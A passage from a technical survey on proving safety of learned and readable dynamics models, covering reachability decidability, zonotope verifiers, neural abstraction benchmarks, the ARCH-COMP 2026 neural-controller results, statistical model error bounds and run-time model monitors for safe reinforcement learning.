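The algorithm's memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the model, though its running time may grow exponentially. If either condition is dropped, the question becomes undecidable. It is undecidable even for a system of ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, a variable that the system can pause and restart without resetting. The reset condition excludes most physical systems. When a valve switches, the water level continues from where it was, so the theorem does not apply even to the tank.

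Piecewise affine models apply a separate linear rule and constant in each region of the state space. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that no algorithm can decide whether such a model ever reaches a given region, even if it has only two state variables and its rules join up without jumps.

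The proof shows that the model can simulate a computer. For example, if a variable is 0.472, it falls between 0.4 and 0.5, which identifies its first digit as 4. The linear rule for that region removes the digit by multiplying by 10 and subtracting 4, leaving 0.72. Two variables can store a computer's entire memory in their digits, and the rules for the different regions act as its program. An algorithm that could decide safety for all these models could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

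According to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023), it is not known whether reachability is decidable for one state variable, even with only two rules. If the state moves continuously, with a constant velocity in each region, Bazille and colleagues report that reachability is decidable with two variables but not with three.

These results apply to readable and unreadable models alike. Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise affine function, and every such function can be represented by some ReLU network. So no algorithm can decide, for every neural dynamics model with two state variables, whether the system stays safe forever. The local rules that Abdulsamad and Peters learned are also piecewise affine, even though an engineer can read each of them.

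Special structure can make the question decidable again. In *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, Varonka and Watanabe (2025) study the piecewise affine updates that compute the best or worst achievable values in a Markov decision process. They ask whether repeated updates ever turn one given list of values into another. An algorithm can always decide this for lists of two values. For longer lists, they prove it decidable if the target is not the list that the updates leave unchanged, or if one list is at least as large as the other in every entry. The number of variables and rules in a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the question is decidable.

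### Linear models over unlimited time

A linear model applies the same rule in every state, but it can still be hard to verify over an unlimited time horizon. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) notes that verification procedures guaranteed to give an answer for linear dynamics exist only under stringent conditions.

The best-known unsolved problem is the Skolem problem, which has been open for decades. The problem is to decide whether a linear system that starts from one known state ever lands exactly on a given plane. A closely related problem is to decide whether the system ever crosses to the other side of the plane, as it would when entering an unsafe region. Mathematicians have algorithms for systems with few variables and for matrices with special properties.

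These open problems matter little for a stable system whose unsafe region lies some distance from its resting point. The state may swing outward at first, but it eventually enters a small region around the resting point and stays there, so an engineer only has to check the steps before then. The hard cases involve several rotations whose combination never repeats. The state may then keep coming closer to the unsafe region, with no obvious step after which checking can stop.

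### What a finite horizon and limited precision change

Whether a piecewise affine model can reach an unsafe state becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed, but deciding it can still take a very long time. Bazille and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for two or more state variables when the number of steps is part of the problem's size. A computer can therefore quickly check a proposed unsafe trajectory, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. Proving that every starting state reaches a goal within the step limit is equally hard.

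The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For example, 3 and 8 from the list 3, 5, 8 add up to the target 11. One state variable stores the position in the list and the running total, and the digits of the other encode which numbers to include. Each step reads one digit and adds the matching number if the digit marks it for inclusion. The unsafe region contains the states whose total equals the target.

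The starting region contains a point for every possible choice. With 30 numbers, there are over a billion choices, even though the model has only two variables and runs for about 30 steps. Verification is difficult because it must cover the whole region of starting states at once, whereas from a single known starting state a computer would only have to simulate those steps.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that checking a ReLU network is also NP-complete. In the worst case, the verifier may have to consider a large share of the on/off combinations of the network's neurons. This does not rule out fast proofs for particular networks, such as those that Wu and colleagues trained in stages for longer verified horizons.

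Limited precision also makes the question decidable. If the model rounds each variable down to a multiple of 2⁻¹⁰ after every step, two variables between 0 and 1 have only about a million possible states, so a program can follow every trajectory until it repeats. But six variables have about 10¹⁸ states. Bazille and colleagues prove that this version of the question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is believed to be harder than any problem in NP. A proof about the rounded model does not guarantee anything about the original unless it accounts for the rounding errors.

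Safety proofs for learned models usually allow any error up to ε at each step, rather than assuming one particular rounding. Bazille and colleagues state that they do not know the complexity of this version of the problem.

Some solvers instead allow a tolerance in their answers. dReal, for example, either proves that a set of conditions has no solution or reports that a slightly looser set would have one. This tolerance lets it handle sines and exponentials over a bounded region. It doesn't weaken dReal's proofs, but it means that a reported violation may be a false alarm.

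### A simple model and a verifier that fails

The 45-degree rotation that upright boxes track so badly is about as simple as a model with two state variables can be:

x' = 0.707x − 0.707y

y' = 0.707x + 0.707y

Suppose both variables start between −1 and 1, and the safety property requires them to stay between −3 and 3. A rotation doesn't change a state's distance from the centre. The farthest starting points are the corners of the square, about 1.41 from the centre, so neither variable ever exceeds about 1.41 in magnitude and the system always stays safe.

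A verifier that encloses the states in an upright box at every step cannot prove this. The box reaches 1.41 after one step, 2 after two, 2.83 after three and 4 after four, so the verified horizon is three steps.

Shorter time steps make the boxes grow even faster. If the verifier divides each 45-degree turn into ten 4.5-degree steps, the box grows by a factor of 2.07 per turn instead of 1.41. Over a full circle, it grows by a factor of 335 instead of 16.

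A zonotope avoids the problem. It consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point reachable from the centre by adding each generator multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The starting square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). The verifier can apply a linear rule exactly by applying it to the centre and each generator. One rotation gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which describe the square standing on its corner. Another gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which describe the starting square again, so two steps of calculation prove safety for all time.

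If the model can be off by 0.01 in each variable at each step, the verifier adds two short generators to the zonotope per step. After ten steps, the zonotope reaches 1.12 and the box almost 33. After 100 steps, the zonotope has 202 generators, and software usually merges some of them to save time, which makes the zonotope slightly larger than necessary. Nonlinear rules also turn a zonotope into another kind of shape, which the verifier then has to enclose.

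### Neural networks as simplified models

A verifier can also fail on a readable model with only one state variable. In one simulated water tank, the level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. The tank starts nearly empty, and the slope of √x becomes infinite as x approaches zero. Flow*, the verifier that VELM uses, relies on derivatives, so it cannot handle this equation.

Abate and colleagues get around the problem by replacing the equation with a small neural network and a proven error bound. In this case, the network is the simplified version. Their program works as follows:

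1. It trains a ReLU network to match the equations at a set of sample states.
2. A solver searches the whole region of interest for a state where the network's error exceeds a chosen bound.
3. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the samples, along with others nearby, and continues training.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the program splits the network into the regions where it is linear. It passes the result to SpaceEx, a verifier for hybrid automata with linear rules.

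The network and its error bound together form an abstraction of the original equations, so the safety proof also holds for those equations. Most on/off combinations of the neurons never occur. The tank's network had 12 neurons, which allow 4,096 combinations, but it had only 6 regions.

Abate and colleagues tested six models over horizons of one to two seconds. Their method, neural abstraction, proved all six safe. Flow* proved only two safe, but it was faster on both. It took 1.3 seconds for a jet engine model and 62 seconds for a steam governor, while neural abstraction took 215 and 219 seconds. On a third model, which nests several functions inside each other, Flow*'s error grew out of control after 17 minutes, while neural abstraction took five minutes to prove the model safe. Flow* also did not prove the safety of the other three models, which contain roots with infinite slopes.

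The method has so far worked only for models with few variables. The solver's check takes the most time and becomes difficult with many variables, and SpaceEx slows down when there are many regions.

### Three levels of detail

*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares three kinds of neural abstraction. Each region has a fixed velocity in the piecewise constant version and a linear rule in the piecewise affine version. The smooth version has no separate regions and uses sigmoid neurons, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1.

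The table gives averages over ten runs. The times cover only the calculation of the reachable set for one second of motion, not the training or the check of the error bound.

| Model | State variables | Error bound, constant | Error bound, affine | Error bound, smooth | Time, constant | Time, affine | Time, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 4.4 s |
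| First model with a root | 2 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 69 s |
| Second model with a root | 2 | 1.97 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 16 s | 4.4 s | 266 s |
| Larger neural network | 2 | 1.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.6 s | 0.04 s | 77 s |
| Four-variable tank | 4 | 2.57 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 16 s | 0.13 s | 30 s |
| Six-variable tank | 6 | – | 1.30 | – | – | 0.26 s | – |

The smooth version was the slowest on every model, although its error bounds were the smallest or tied for smallest. The piecewise constant version was the fastest on the two easiest models but slower than the affine version on the other three, which Edwards and colleagues attribute to its larger errors. Each version used a different verifier, so some of the differences in speed may be due to software.

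The "larger neural network" in the table is a learned dynamics model with three hidden layers, so it comes closest to the neural models that Wu and colleagues verify. Analyzing it directly with Flow* took 205 seconds. The affine version took 18 seconds, including training and the error check, but added an error of up to 0.20.

Few runs failed. The reachable set calculation failed twice for the smooth version of the second model with a root and once for the constant version of the four-variable tank. Another four runs exceeded the 30-minute limit, three of them on the six-variable tank. These counts understate how often a single attempt fails, because each run started four attempts in parallel and kept the first to finish. In a separate test with single attempts and a slightly larger network, the affine version of the second model with a root succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs.

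Edwards and colleagues did not check the reachable sets against any unsafe region, so a short running time in the table does not mean that the set was small enough to prove anything useful.

### When a coarser model helps

Suppose the true rule for a vehicle's distance from its lane centre is x' = 0.9x − 0.1x³, for x between −1 and 1. An engineer replaces it with the simpler rule x' = 0.85x + e, where e is an error term. In this range, 0.85x is always within 0.05 of the true rule, so e lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

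If x starts within ±0.5 and has to stay within ±0.6, the simpler model allows a one-line proof that doesn't involve the cubic term. The next value is at most 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.475 in magnitude, so x never leaves ±0.5.

Now suppose x also has to be within ±0.2 at step 20. The simpler model gives a range of ±0.34, so the proof fails. This is a false alarm, because the true rule brings x within ±0.07. A coarse model therefore makes a property easier to prove if it has a wide margin, but makes the proof impossible if the margin is too narrow.

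A tighter error bound can make it possible to verify the coarse model. The difference of 0.05 occurs only at x = ±1, and the one-line proof has already shown that x stays within ±0.5, where the two rules differ by at most 0.014. With this smaller bound, the range at step 20 is about ±0.11, and the proof succeeds.

Edwards and colleagues apply the same idea by calculating a separate error bound for each region of a neural abstraction. In the single-attempt test, this cut the affine version's average error from 0.14 to 0.07 and raised its success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. The constant version succeeded every time, and its average calculation time fell from 16 seconds to 8. Checking the extra bounds took two seconds or less.

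A large error can also slow the calculation. It widens the reachable set, which then spreads over more regions, and the verifier has to follow the part in each region separately. A coarse model may therefore take longer to analyze than a more accurate one, even though each of its rules is simpler.

### The 2026 verification competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for software that verifies systems with continuous dynamics, has a category for systems with a neural network controller. The dynamics are equations known in advance, so the category tests only part of the problem of verifying a learned dynamics model. Sasaki and colleagues report the results of the 2026 edition, in which four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The networks had fewer than about a thousand neurons.

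The table shows how many programs proved the safety property, found a violation or reached no answer. Not every program attempted every benchmark.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Proofs | Violations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | 2 | 0 | 1 |
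| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 0.4 s | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | 1, for a smaller starting region | 0 | 1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 0 | 3 | 0 |
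| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attitude control row leaves out immrax because the competition report lists its result as a violation in one place and a proof in another. The table also leaves out a benchmark for avoiding collisions between aircraft, whose result depends on the aircraft's initial vertical speed.

The number of state variables does not predict which benchmarks are hard to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, but no program verified spacecraft docking, which has four variables and linear dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the docking benchmark's nonlinear safety limit, which allows the spacecraft to move faster when it is farther from its target.

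This explanation is probably incomplete, because CORA's reachable set also grew out of control during the 40 seconds, and a simpler limit would not have prevented that. The limit also leaves almost no margin at the start, since the fastest initial states have a speed of 0.396 and the limit at the closest initial position is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the range of initial velocities, which lowered the top initial speed to 0.198.

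CartPole is difficult for a different reason. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and by the end the cart and pole must be almost perfectly still. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps add padding, much as the short steps do in the rotation example. CORA's proof covers a starting region 40 percent as wide as the original in each of the four variables, or less than 3 percent of its volume.

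The navigation benchmark is the clearest evidence that controller size is not the main factor in how hard verification is. Its two controllers steer the same robot, and each has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained in the ordinary way on single points, and the other was trained robustly on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach verified only the robust one.

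The programs also differed in speed and results on identical problems. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting region one-hundredth as wide in each of six variables. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the others found proofs, because it modeled the controller as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds.

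The set of solved benchmarks has hardly changed since 2025. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum after its developers rewrote part of the code.

### Proofs, measurements and the choice of tool

The theorems show that unlimited time, many possible starting states and switching between rules can each make verification hard or impossible in the worst case. They give no reason to prefer readable equations to neural networks, since verification is undecidable for some two-variable models of both kinds. Verification is always decidable for a finite-state model, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

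Experiments on small simulated systems show that more detailed models are harder to verify. In Edwards and colleagues' experiments, the affine version was usually the best compromise between detail and ease of verification, but a different set of models or a stricter safety property could change that.

Much of the remaining limit on verification depends on the tool. The rotation can be verified for three steps with boxes and for any number of steps with zonotopes. VESPA's CartPole proofs mostly ended because the verifier ran out of memory. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a model is too complex, unless several good verifiers fail for the same reason.

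None of the experiments described here tests Wang and Zhu's claim directly by changing only the kind of model. Edwards and colleagues come closest with their learned network, but they did not time the verifier on the equations that produced the network's training data.

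## Whether a proof about the model holds for the real system

A safety proof applies to a model of the machine, such as equations, a network or a set of regions, rather than to the machine itself. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), write that verification gives a high degree of confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". They consider mismatches inevitable in open environments. Accurate physical models are also expensive to develop and often intractable to verify, so proofs usually use simplified models.

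Most of the methods described so far answer this objection with a model error bound. The table compares four ways to obtain one.

| Method | Source of the error bound | What has to be true | Far from the data, the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhu, equations | Largest error on the recorded transitions | Later transitions almost never have a larger error | Stays the same |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, Gaussian process | Predicted uncertainty, scaled using a limit on the function's norm | The kernel suits the system and the norm limit is high enough | Widens |
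| Wicker and colleagues, Bayesian neural network | Distribution over weights, from a prior and the data | The prior and noise model are right, and training finds the correct distribution | Usually widens, depending on the prior |
| Ma and colleagues, neural network | Errors on held-out trajectories | New trajectories come from the same source, with the same controller | Depends only on the time step |

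Data alone cannot establish any of these assumptions, but collecting fresh trajectories with the finished controller makes Ma and colleagues' assumption reasonable until the machine or its surroundings change. Engineers cannot check a limit on a function's norm this way, but a correct limit gives a bound that holds for every state at once, which calibration does not.

### How a small risk per step adds up

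VELM's guarantee after H steps is (1 − q)ᴴ, where q is the probability at each step that the real next state is outside the predicted range. If q is 0.001, the guarantee falls to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, after 200 steps.

An engineer usually starts from the other end, with a total risk δ that she is willing to accept. She needs

(1 − q)ᴴ ≥ 1 − δ, and therefore q ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H)

For a total risk of 0.05 over 200 steps, q can be at most 0.00026, or about one miss in 3,900 steps. A machine that makes 50 decisions a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour, so for the same total risk q can be at most about 3 in 10 million.

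Dividing the total risk by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer, 0.00025. This simpler rule also holds when a miss at one step makes a miss at the next more likely, because the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step.

Wang and Zhu appear to print a different condition, q < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H). For 200 steps, the right-hand side is so close to 1 that almost any miss rate would satisfy it. Even for a single step with δ = 0.05, it would allow miss rates up to 65 percent, when the correct limit is 5 percent. The formula is probably a misprint, and the theorem does not depend on it.

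Showing that q is small enough takes a lot of data. If the error range is fixed in advance, an engineer would need about 11,700 independent new transitions, all inside the range, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that q is below 0.00026. Successive steps of an episode are not independent, so it is safer to count whole episodes. If 59 new episodes of 200 steps contain no miss, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 5 percent of episodes contain one. This takes 11,800 steps, about the same amount of data.

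### Why the largest observed error is not a bound

Wang and Zhu assume that, with enough data, an ε that covers every recorded transition will almost always cover new ones too. They do not give a formula for how much data is enough.

Suppose an engineer fits the model to one set of data and measures its errors on n other transitions from the same source. The next transition then has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of having a larger error than all of them. With 1,000 transitions, this average risk is about 0.001 per step, which is too high for a 200-step task. VELM measures errors on the same data it used to fit the equations, so they may be much smaller than the errors on new data, as happened with SINDy on the WAM robot arm.

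The bound is even less reliable in states unlike those in the data. In the pendulum model that replaces sin θ with θ, the error in that term at 90 degrees is about 430 times the largest error on swings of up to 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees).

When the machine moves outside the range its model predicted, VELM refits the model. This corrects the range for later use, but the machine has already made the unpredicted move.

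### A new controller visits different states

Wang and Zhu state the miss probability q for every state and action. In a deterministic system, a given state and action always lead to the same next state, which is either inside the predicted range or outside it. A miss rate of 0.001 therefore only makes sense as the share of misses among the states and actions that a particular controller encounters. Another controller may have a much higher miss rate.

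For example, suppose the model is wrong in only one corner of the state space, and the old controller spends 0.1 percent of its time there. If the new controller spends half its time in that corner, the miss rate rises from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, although neither the model nor the machine has changed.

Reinforcement learning makes such a shift likely. Training inside a learned model favours actions for which the model predicts a high reward, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong. VELM's shield limits how far the controller can go by keeping it in the verified sets. But VELM calculates those sets from the learned model and does not check whether they contain any data.

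Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting new data with the latest controller in every round. Their final guarantee also depends on starting states drawn independently from the distribution the machine will face in use, so engineers have to repeat the calibration if that distribution changes.

### A model that passes its test but lacks a wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, shows that a model can fail badly after an apparently perfect test. It studies code world models, in which a large language model writes a program that predicts the next state, and a planner uses the program to choose actions. The program passes if it reproduces the transitions in a sample of random test runs. Aguilar Martín calls this verification, though it is a test and not a proof.

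If an event occurs in a random run with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the probability that the event occurs during a whole run, not at a single step. With r = 0.0024 and 100 runs, the probability of missing the event is about 0.79. It takes about 1,250 runs to bring that probability below 0.05.

In the main experiment, a cart moves along a line for 80 steps, starting near position 0. It earns a small reward at positions below −6 and a large one at positions above 12. A wall blocks the way to the large reward and stops the cart on contact. The faulty model is the correct program without the lines that describe the wall, so its predictions are exact except at the wall.

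The planner simulates many action sequences in the model, takes the first action of the best one and plans again. With the correct model, it drives the cart left and collects the small reward. With the faulty model, it drives the cart right towards the large reward. The cart hits the wall and keeps pushing against it, because each new plan predicts that the cart will pass through. This happened in all 20 episodes at every wall position.

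| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Reward with the correct model | Reward with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

The reward in the last row is higher only because the large reward tapers off gradually, so a cart stuck at position 10 still receives a little of it.

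If no test run touches the wall, the faulty model's largest observed error is zero. An engineer following VELM's rule would therefore set ε to zero, even though the error at the wall is as large as 4.2. A verifier could then correctly prove that the cart reaches the large reward in the model.

A stricter test did not help in these experiments. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from one billionth to 0.3, and the test was equally likely to miss the error at the wall, which was serious but confined to one place. The test did catch an error in the model's friction that was present everywhere but harmless. A model with twice the correct drag failed every time, although the planner earned exactly as much reward with it as with the correct model.

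### How much smoothness helps

A serious error is harder to hide in a smooth system. Suppose the real system and the model both change by at most L per unit of distance. The gap between them then changes by at most 2L, so a gap of η at one point stays above a tolerance of ε everywhere within a distance of

(η − ε) / 2L

For an error of 4.2, a tolerance of 0.01 and L = 5.77, this distance is 0.36. The error must therefore affect a whole neighbourhood, which random runs are more likely to enter. Aguilar Martín proves that, with high probability, the cart's test rules out an error this large for any pair of functions with L up to 5.77.

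That result covers only the region that random runs reach, and just 1.9 percent of the misled planner's model queries were in that region. The theorem also doesn't cover the wall, because the cart's speed drops to zero instantly there and no finite L describes that change. The Gaussian process methods have the same limitation with abrupt dynamics.

### When a language model can repair the program

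Aguilar Martín also had two sizes of GPT-5.4 write the program from 40 random runs and a description that left out the wall. With the wall at position 8, 20 of 40 independent samples contained no contact with it, so no learner could have inferred the wall from them. Every program written from those 20 samples passed the test but sent the planner into the wall.

When the sample contained a contact, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop. Qwen, a model from another developer, was given the same kind of evidence in a few trials and never found the rule. Its patches fitted only the observed contacts, and the test rejected them.

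The repairs failed when the obstacle was a region in a plane, a patch where a moving object gets stuck if it enters. None of the 156 programs written from samples that included a contact described the patch correctly. Most often, they replaced it with a limit on one coordinate, as if it were another wall.

Further tests showed that the language model's difficulty was in working out where the patch lay. Given the patch's shape and location, it worked out the missing number for all 20 samples, but given the shape without the location, it succeeded for none. A three-line least-squares fit found both missing numbers for 12 of the 20, so the evidence was often sufficient.

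All these results come from small simulations that Aguilar Martín designed so that a planner would exploit the missing rule. They show that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. The failure also depends on the planner, since a second planner whose search rarely reached the false reward lost almost nothing by using the faulty model.

The companion paper on board games, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), gives another reason to distrust random test runs. In one game, a rule compares the players' material when play reaches a fixed cap. This rule decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players, so its frequency in random testing was a poor guide to its importance in use.

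### Checking the model while the system runs

The cart with the faulty model pushes against the wall for the rest of the episode, even though the first contact already shows that the model is wrong. Aguilar Martín therefore tried a planner that avoids simulated paths through places where a prediction has failed. After one contact with the wall or the pendulum's stop, this planner no longer exploited the model's error. For a round patch, the method failed in 7 of 20 episodes in the hardest setting.

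Fulton and Platzer had already given the strongest reply to the objection that a proof covers only the model. Their 2018 method, Justified Speculative Control, combines a proof that a controller is safe for an explicit model with a run-time check of whether the real system still fits that model. An engineer describes the machine with differential equations, writes a control program that may allow several actions in each state, and proves the program safe in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover.

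An algorithm called ModelPlex turns the proven model into two run-time checks and proves them correct. The controller monitor tests whether the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the last observed transition agrees with the equations. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The equations predict a speed of 11 metres per second and a distance of 5.25 metres, so if the measured speed is 10.6 metres per second, the model monitor reports a mismatch. Real measurements are never exact, so a practical model has to include a range of disturbances.

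At each step, the program runs the model monitor on the last transition. If the transition fits the model, the learner may choose any action that the controller monitor allows. Otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the system reaches is safe, including those reached during learning.

In a simulated adaptive cruise control system, after 100,000 training steps, the method's controller crashed from none of 12,848 starting states, while a controller from ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492. But in 12,375 of those cases, the method's controller braked too much and lost the car in front. It kept a steady following distance in only the other 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary controller.

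In a second test, the simulation sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the model did not allow for. When this happened in 5 percent of cases, the new controller crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, while the ordinary controller still crashed from more than 10,000. When it happened in 50 percent of cases, the new controller crashed from 41 starting states, and a version that rewarded the learner for returning to states where the model was accurate crashed from 34.

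Fulton and Platzer let the learner choose any action after a mismatch because, they reason, the proof no longer identifies the safe actions and so no longer justifies restricting the learner to them. But this leaves the system without any guarantee just when something unexpected has happened. A designer with a trusted emergency action, such as stopping the vehicle, could require it instead.

A monitor also reacts only after a prediction has failed. If a car's brakes are weaker than modeled, the monitor detects this the first time the car slows down gently, while there is still room to adapt. But if the model leaves out a wall, the monitor detects the error only when the car hits that wall.

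### Proving safety for several models at once

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the dependence on a single model. Engineers prepare a set of candidate models before the system runs, each with its own proven controller and monitors. The algorithm, µlearning, then repeats four steps:

1. It discards every candidate that does not fit the last observed transition.
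2. It finds the actions that all the remaining candidates' controller monitors allow.
3. The reinforcement learning algorithm chooses one of these actions.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learner updates its controller from the result.

Suppose a car is closing in on the car ahead at 12 metres per second. Its brakes should slow it at 6 metres per second squared, but they may be working at only 75 or 50 percent of full strength. The distance needed to avoid a collision is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 12 metres at full strength, 16 metres at 75 percent and 24 metres at 50 percent. While all three strengths remain candidates, the car has to start braking at 24 metres. If it first brakes lightly at a greater distance and gets three-quarters of the expected deceleration, only the 75 percent candidate remains. At the same closing speed,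 it can then wait until 16 metres to start braking.

The safety proof assumes that one candidate model is accurate. That model fits every observed transition, so the algorithm never discards it. The learner therefore takes only actions that the accurate model's controller allows, and the proof for that model shows that the next state is safe. The algorithm does not have to identify which candidate is accurate.

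Discarding a wrong candidate removes restrictions, so a second version of the algorithm favours actions that would distinguish between the candidates, like the light braking in the example. Fulton and Platzer prove that the probability of a wrong candidate remaining tends to zero if every state has an action that is safe under all the candidates and would show that candidate to be wrong. If no such action exists, wrong candidates may remain indefinitely.

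In the cart example, suppose one candidate model has a wall at position 8 and the other has no wall. Both make the same predictions until the cart reaches that position, and going there is unsafe if the wall exists. µlearning therefore retains both models and keeps the cart away from position 8. If there is no wall, the cart misses the large reward unnecessarily, but testing for the wall would have risked a crash.

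### Where the candidate models come from

Fulton and Platzer generate candidate models by changing a model and its proof together. One change replaces an unknown quantity, such as braking force, with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the controller more cautious to compensate. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and the new controller keeps clear of the whole circle.

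A program can also learn a model directly from recordings if the model's equations belong to a limited class of linear equations. According to the published version of *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, this takes an exhaustive search of the possible equations. The program then derives a controller from the equations' solutions and builds a proof that KeYmaera X can check.

These changes work on explicit equations and would be hard to apply to a neural network, because someone has to know which part of the model describes the brakes. Fulton and Platzer argue that engineers must understand a learned model to know which safety properties a proof about it ensures. This is a more specific argument for readable models than the hope that they are generally easier to verify.

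The main experiment used adaptive cruise control again, with the car's acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor that changed at random between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, µlearning had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204. µlearning also earned more reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The program restored the full set of candidates when the car moved to the second task.

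In these experiments, the set of candidates always contained the true model, as the method assumes. The programs also used a simplified, discrete-step version of the equations, and Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs do not strictly cover the code that ran. They point to existing software that can produce verified code and avoid both problems.

### If none of the candidates is right

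Suppose the brakes in the example actually work at 40 percent, which none of the three candidates allows for. The car then needs 30 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes lightly from far away, the result contradicts all three candidates while there is still time to react. If it first brakes at 24 metres, which would be safe under any of the candidates, it crashes even at full braking.

µlearning has no safe response once it has discarded every candidate. The published algorithm allows an action if all the remaining models permit it, and when no models remain, every action meets this condition. The theorem excludes the case by assumption, so a real system would need a separate emergency rule for it.

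Engineers can reduce the danger by adding more candidates, but each one may rule out further actions. The theory requires every state to have at least one action that all the remaining candidates allow. If the candidates cover a pedestrian running in any direction at any speed, a car in a narrow street may have no such action.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* develops the same idea with ranges instead of a list. The equations may contain unknown functions, with bounds that depend on adjustable parameters. Before the system runs, engineers prove the controller safe for every function within the bounds. The controller then tightens the bounds as it collects data. In the braking example, it could start by assuming a braking strength between 40 and 100 percent and narrow that range after each use of the brakes. An agent can also learn how to allocate a safety budget among the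 inferences it makes from data.

A range covers the values between the candidates, so the engineer does not have to guess the brakes' exact strength. She still has to choose a starting range that contains the true value and equations that include every effect that matters. For example, equations with no term for a wall cannot represent one, whatever their parameter values.
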